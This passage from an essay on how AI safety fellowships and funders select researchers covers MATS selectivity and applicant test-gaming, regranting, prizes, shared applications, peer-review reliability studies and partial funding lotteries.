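Kidd answered that MATS had become more selective and that its fellows' measured technical ability had risen. He hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar. He also said he would bet that participants in SPAR, the remote part-time programme, had less impact on average than MATS fellows. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. The critic had never claimed that selection was useless, and said a falling acceptance rate was what you would expect if more people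 were trying to game the process.

A programme's acceptance rate doesn't show how well it selects fellows. Take again the programme with 1,000 applicants and 100 places, where 70% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others pass the test, and about 28 of the 100 fellows succeed. Now suppose its reputation attracts another 1,000 people who have practised for the test. Of these, 5% are strong applicants who would succeed as fellows. The strong applicants in this group pass 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the number of successful fellows falls from 28 to about 14. If the extra applicants had been like the first 1,000, the acceptance rate would also have been 5%, but the programme could have raised its pass mark and chosen better fellows.

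The other evidence is mixed. Mentors' ratings didn't rise steadily over the four cohorts MATS has compared, which is less favourable than Kidd suggested, but they didn't fall either. If applicants were increasingly training for the coding test, its scores should have become less predictive of performance. The three cohorts with data show no such trend, but they are too small to rule one out. Fellows with higher coding scores got lower marks for alignment with MATS's mission. This fits the critic's worry, but it could also result from how mentors weigh one strength against another.

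Kidd agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about research execution, and saw this as a strength of the programme. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. Another commenter's simpler explanation was that the first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and most of them had already applied by the time the programme grew.

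Overall, the evidence better supports a change in what MATS selects for than a general decline. The critic suggested tracking each mentor's ratings over time to see whether individual mentors had become more or less satisfied with their fellows. MATS could also ask every new fellow to explain, without help, why a trained AI system might seek power. Applicants would have no reason to prepare for the question if MATS used the answers only to compare cohorts.

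### Does the field train too many researchers?

A related criticism is that AI safety's training programmes look for researchers even though the field also needs managers, advocates and people who can work with governments. One critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism said they most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and media engagement.

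The critic worries that many people now doing advocacy or running organisations first had to enter the field as researchers. An excellent advocate who is only a good researcher would be rejected at that stage. Kidd similarly thought the field valued founders too little compared with researchers.

Employers have good reasons to want some research ability in other jobs too. One person with a lot of hiring experience said they could teach a technical person to manage people, but couldn't give a professional manager the technical understanding needed to set priorities. The same person had hired four people whose commitment to the field wasn't obvious from their CVs, and thought someone else might have rejected two or three of them.

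The criticism is strongest for jobs such as advocacy and event management. It suggests that research fellowships reject some people who would be valuable elsewhere, and rarely tell them so. It doesn't show that the field has too many good researchers, since employers still struggle to find senior ones.

### Small grants and local judges

Each of the main alternatives moves the cost or the risk to someone else.

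| Method | Main cost | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Small exploratory grants | A few thousand dollars each, plus administration | Career changers; people without savings |
| Regranting | One person's mistake or friendship can decide | Theorists whose work a regrantor understands |
| Prize competitions | Entrants' unpaid time | People without contacts; theorists, if the judges are experts |
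| Payment for finished work | Researchers must support themselves first | People who choose problems well |
| Shared applications and referrals | Staff time; programmes may share mistakes | People with little free time; those who narrowly missed a place |
| Partial lotteries | A weaker proposal can beat a stronger one | People without contacts who pass the first screen |

Exploratory grants are most useful when CVs are little help in judging applicants. Suppose a funder has $300,000 and CVs don't help it choose, so 10% of the people it picks would be strong enough to succeed. Ten grants of $30,000 would produce one success. The funder could instead give 50 people $3,000 each for a short project, then give $30,000 each to five of the most promising. If 60% of the strong recipients and 10% of the others look promising after the project, this would produce two successes for the same money. But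 if screening by CV had already raised the share of strong applicants to 28%, the two-stage approach would increase the number of successes only from 2.8 to 3.5.

BlueDot's 1,359 rapid grants are the largest experiment of this kind in AI safety, but that number doesn't show how many recipients became researchers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that in other sciences, research output per dollar tends to fall as grants get larger. This supports spreading money more widely, although the underlying studies didn't assign grant sizes at random. A short grant does little for a theorist if nobody can judge the result.

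Regranting can help that theorist, who would need to convince only one person with a budget. The proposal above that scored 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3 would get funded if either person who gave it a 10 were a regrantor. Kidd took a similar chance when he asked Neel Nanda to become a MATS mentor. Nanda had relatively few papers then and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the field's most impactful mentors and researchers.

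Like Manifund's highlights, this success was picked out afterwards. Manifund's 331 regrants averaged about $15,000. A fair test would be to choose 50 of them at random and ask experts to compare their results with those of 50 similar grants made by a committee. Regrantors can also fund their friends, so a funder who wants to reach people without contacts has to give budgets to regrantors outside Berkeley and London.

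### Prizes and payment after the fact

Prizes avoid the need to predict who will do well. ARC's competition paid eight of its 25 entrants an average of $8,750, and gave people without contacts a way to get an expert to read their ideas. The other 17 received no prize money, so the competition better suited people who could afford to work unpaid. Prize competitions in science have the same drawback and tend to favour well-funded laboratories. Prizes also do little for people whose strength is choosing problems, since the organiser has already chosen one.

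Funders can reward researchers' choice of problem by paying for unsolicited work after it is finished. Germany's Max Planck Society does something similar on a large scale by appointing leading scientists as directors and giving them money every year to study whatever they like. But it chooses directors for their long records of achievement, which newcomers lack, and 82% of its directors in 2021 were men. An AI safety funder could offer smaller payments, such as $10,000 for an excellent independent paper, but the researcher would still have to cover living expenses while writing it.

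### Sharing applications

Programmes could pass on what they learn about applicants they turn down. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling people when they met the standard but there was no room, listing similar programmes in rejection emails, and letting people who narrowly missed one programme go straight to the interview stage of another. With applicants' permission, programmes could also keep a shared database of promising people. Some already recommend rejected candidates to each other informally. In one cohort, five people whom Nanda had not selected found other MATS mentors.

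Most of these ideas cost little, but a shared form alone would save applicants only a small part of their time. The unsuccessful MATS applicant spent 22 hours applying, four of them on the general form. Five such applications would take 110 hours, and sharing the general form would save 16. Sharing the results of the coding assessment and the work test as well would save 36.

The United States government used to run a much more ambitious scheme, the Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment, and every federal agency recognised the result. Those who found a post then had two paid years in which they and the agency could decide whether it suited them both. A similar scheme in AI safety would save many hours of repeated testing, but someone who did badly on the shared test could be rejected everywhere. Sharing only good results would be safer,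 because people who did badly could still try again elsewhere.

### How much do reviewers disagree?

The case for lotteries rests on the claim that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' ratings and comments on 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score. According to UW–Madison, where some of the researchers worked, the study shows that reviewers couldn't tell the remaining proposals apart once the weaker ones had been removed.

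Reviewers agree more when they see a wider range of proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, averaging 0.50 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so replacing a few unusual reviewers would do little to reduce it. Hesselberg and colleagues expected clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

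Reviewers' combined scores can be informative even when the reviewers disagree. Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers had noticed something the CV didn't show.

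In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores in the best 20%. The scores predicted productivity poorly, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Only grants with scores in the best 2% were clearly more productive. Since the NIH often funds between 10% and 20% of applications, many of its decisions fall in the range where scores are least useful.

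Both analyses cover only funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that the few projects funded despite worse scores weren't chosen at random, and that NIH staff negotiate with applicants to fix problems the reviewers found. Both practices could make the scores look less accurate than they were. Even so, reviewers probably can recognise weak proposals and a few outstanding ones but do little better than guess when choosing among the rest. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* had similar trouble agreeing.

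### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from those that remain. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for early-stage research. Reviewers see anonymous six-page applications and decide only whether each is viable and potentially transformative. In a survey of 126 applicants, 63% found a lottery acceptable for this kind of grant, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has tried a version in which reviewers first choose the best proposals and the lottery decides among the other good ones.

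*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a simple lottery can reject a proposal while funding a clearly worse one. The Volkswagen version reduces this problem by protecting the very best proposals. A funder loses little by choosing randomly among the rest if its scores are as weak as the NIH's were.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has tested a lottery on a larger scale. Since 2022, it has drawn lots among good proposals for grants of up to £10,000. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or British Asian background made up a larger share of both applicants and winners in the first three years. The total number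 of applicants also rose. Some people may have applied because they thought a lottery gave them a fairer chance. If so, a lottery could reach people who otherwise wouldn't apply. Other changes over the same years could also have contributed to these increases.

No one yet knows whether the lottery leads to better research. The British Academy's *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* promised an analysis of grant outcomes after the trial ends, and the academy has since extended the trial to 2028. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a stronger test for a British health funder. A lottery would decide some grants and a committee would decide others, and researchers would compare the benefits to patients. Lotteries save reviewers time, but pilot studies suggest that applicants spend just as long on their proposals.

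A lottery would be hard to use for fellowships because mentors want to choose whom they work with. It would also come too late for the 1,187 applicants whom MATS's second stage removed in summer 2026, unless the draw included some of them. Small grants are a better place to start because they don't require a mentor. A funder could take 200 people just below its usual standard, give $3,000 to a random 100 of them, and check what all 200 were doing two years later. The grants would cost $300,000. The funder would have nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting an effect if the grants raised the share of people doing safety research from 20% to 40%, but a little over a one in three chance if they raised it only to 30%. It could also count some of its false negatives, the people who succeeded without a grant.
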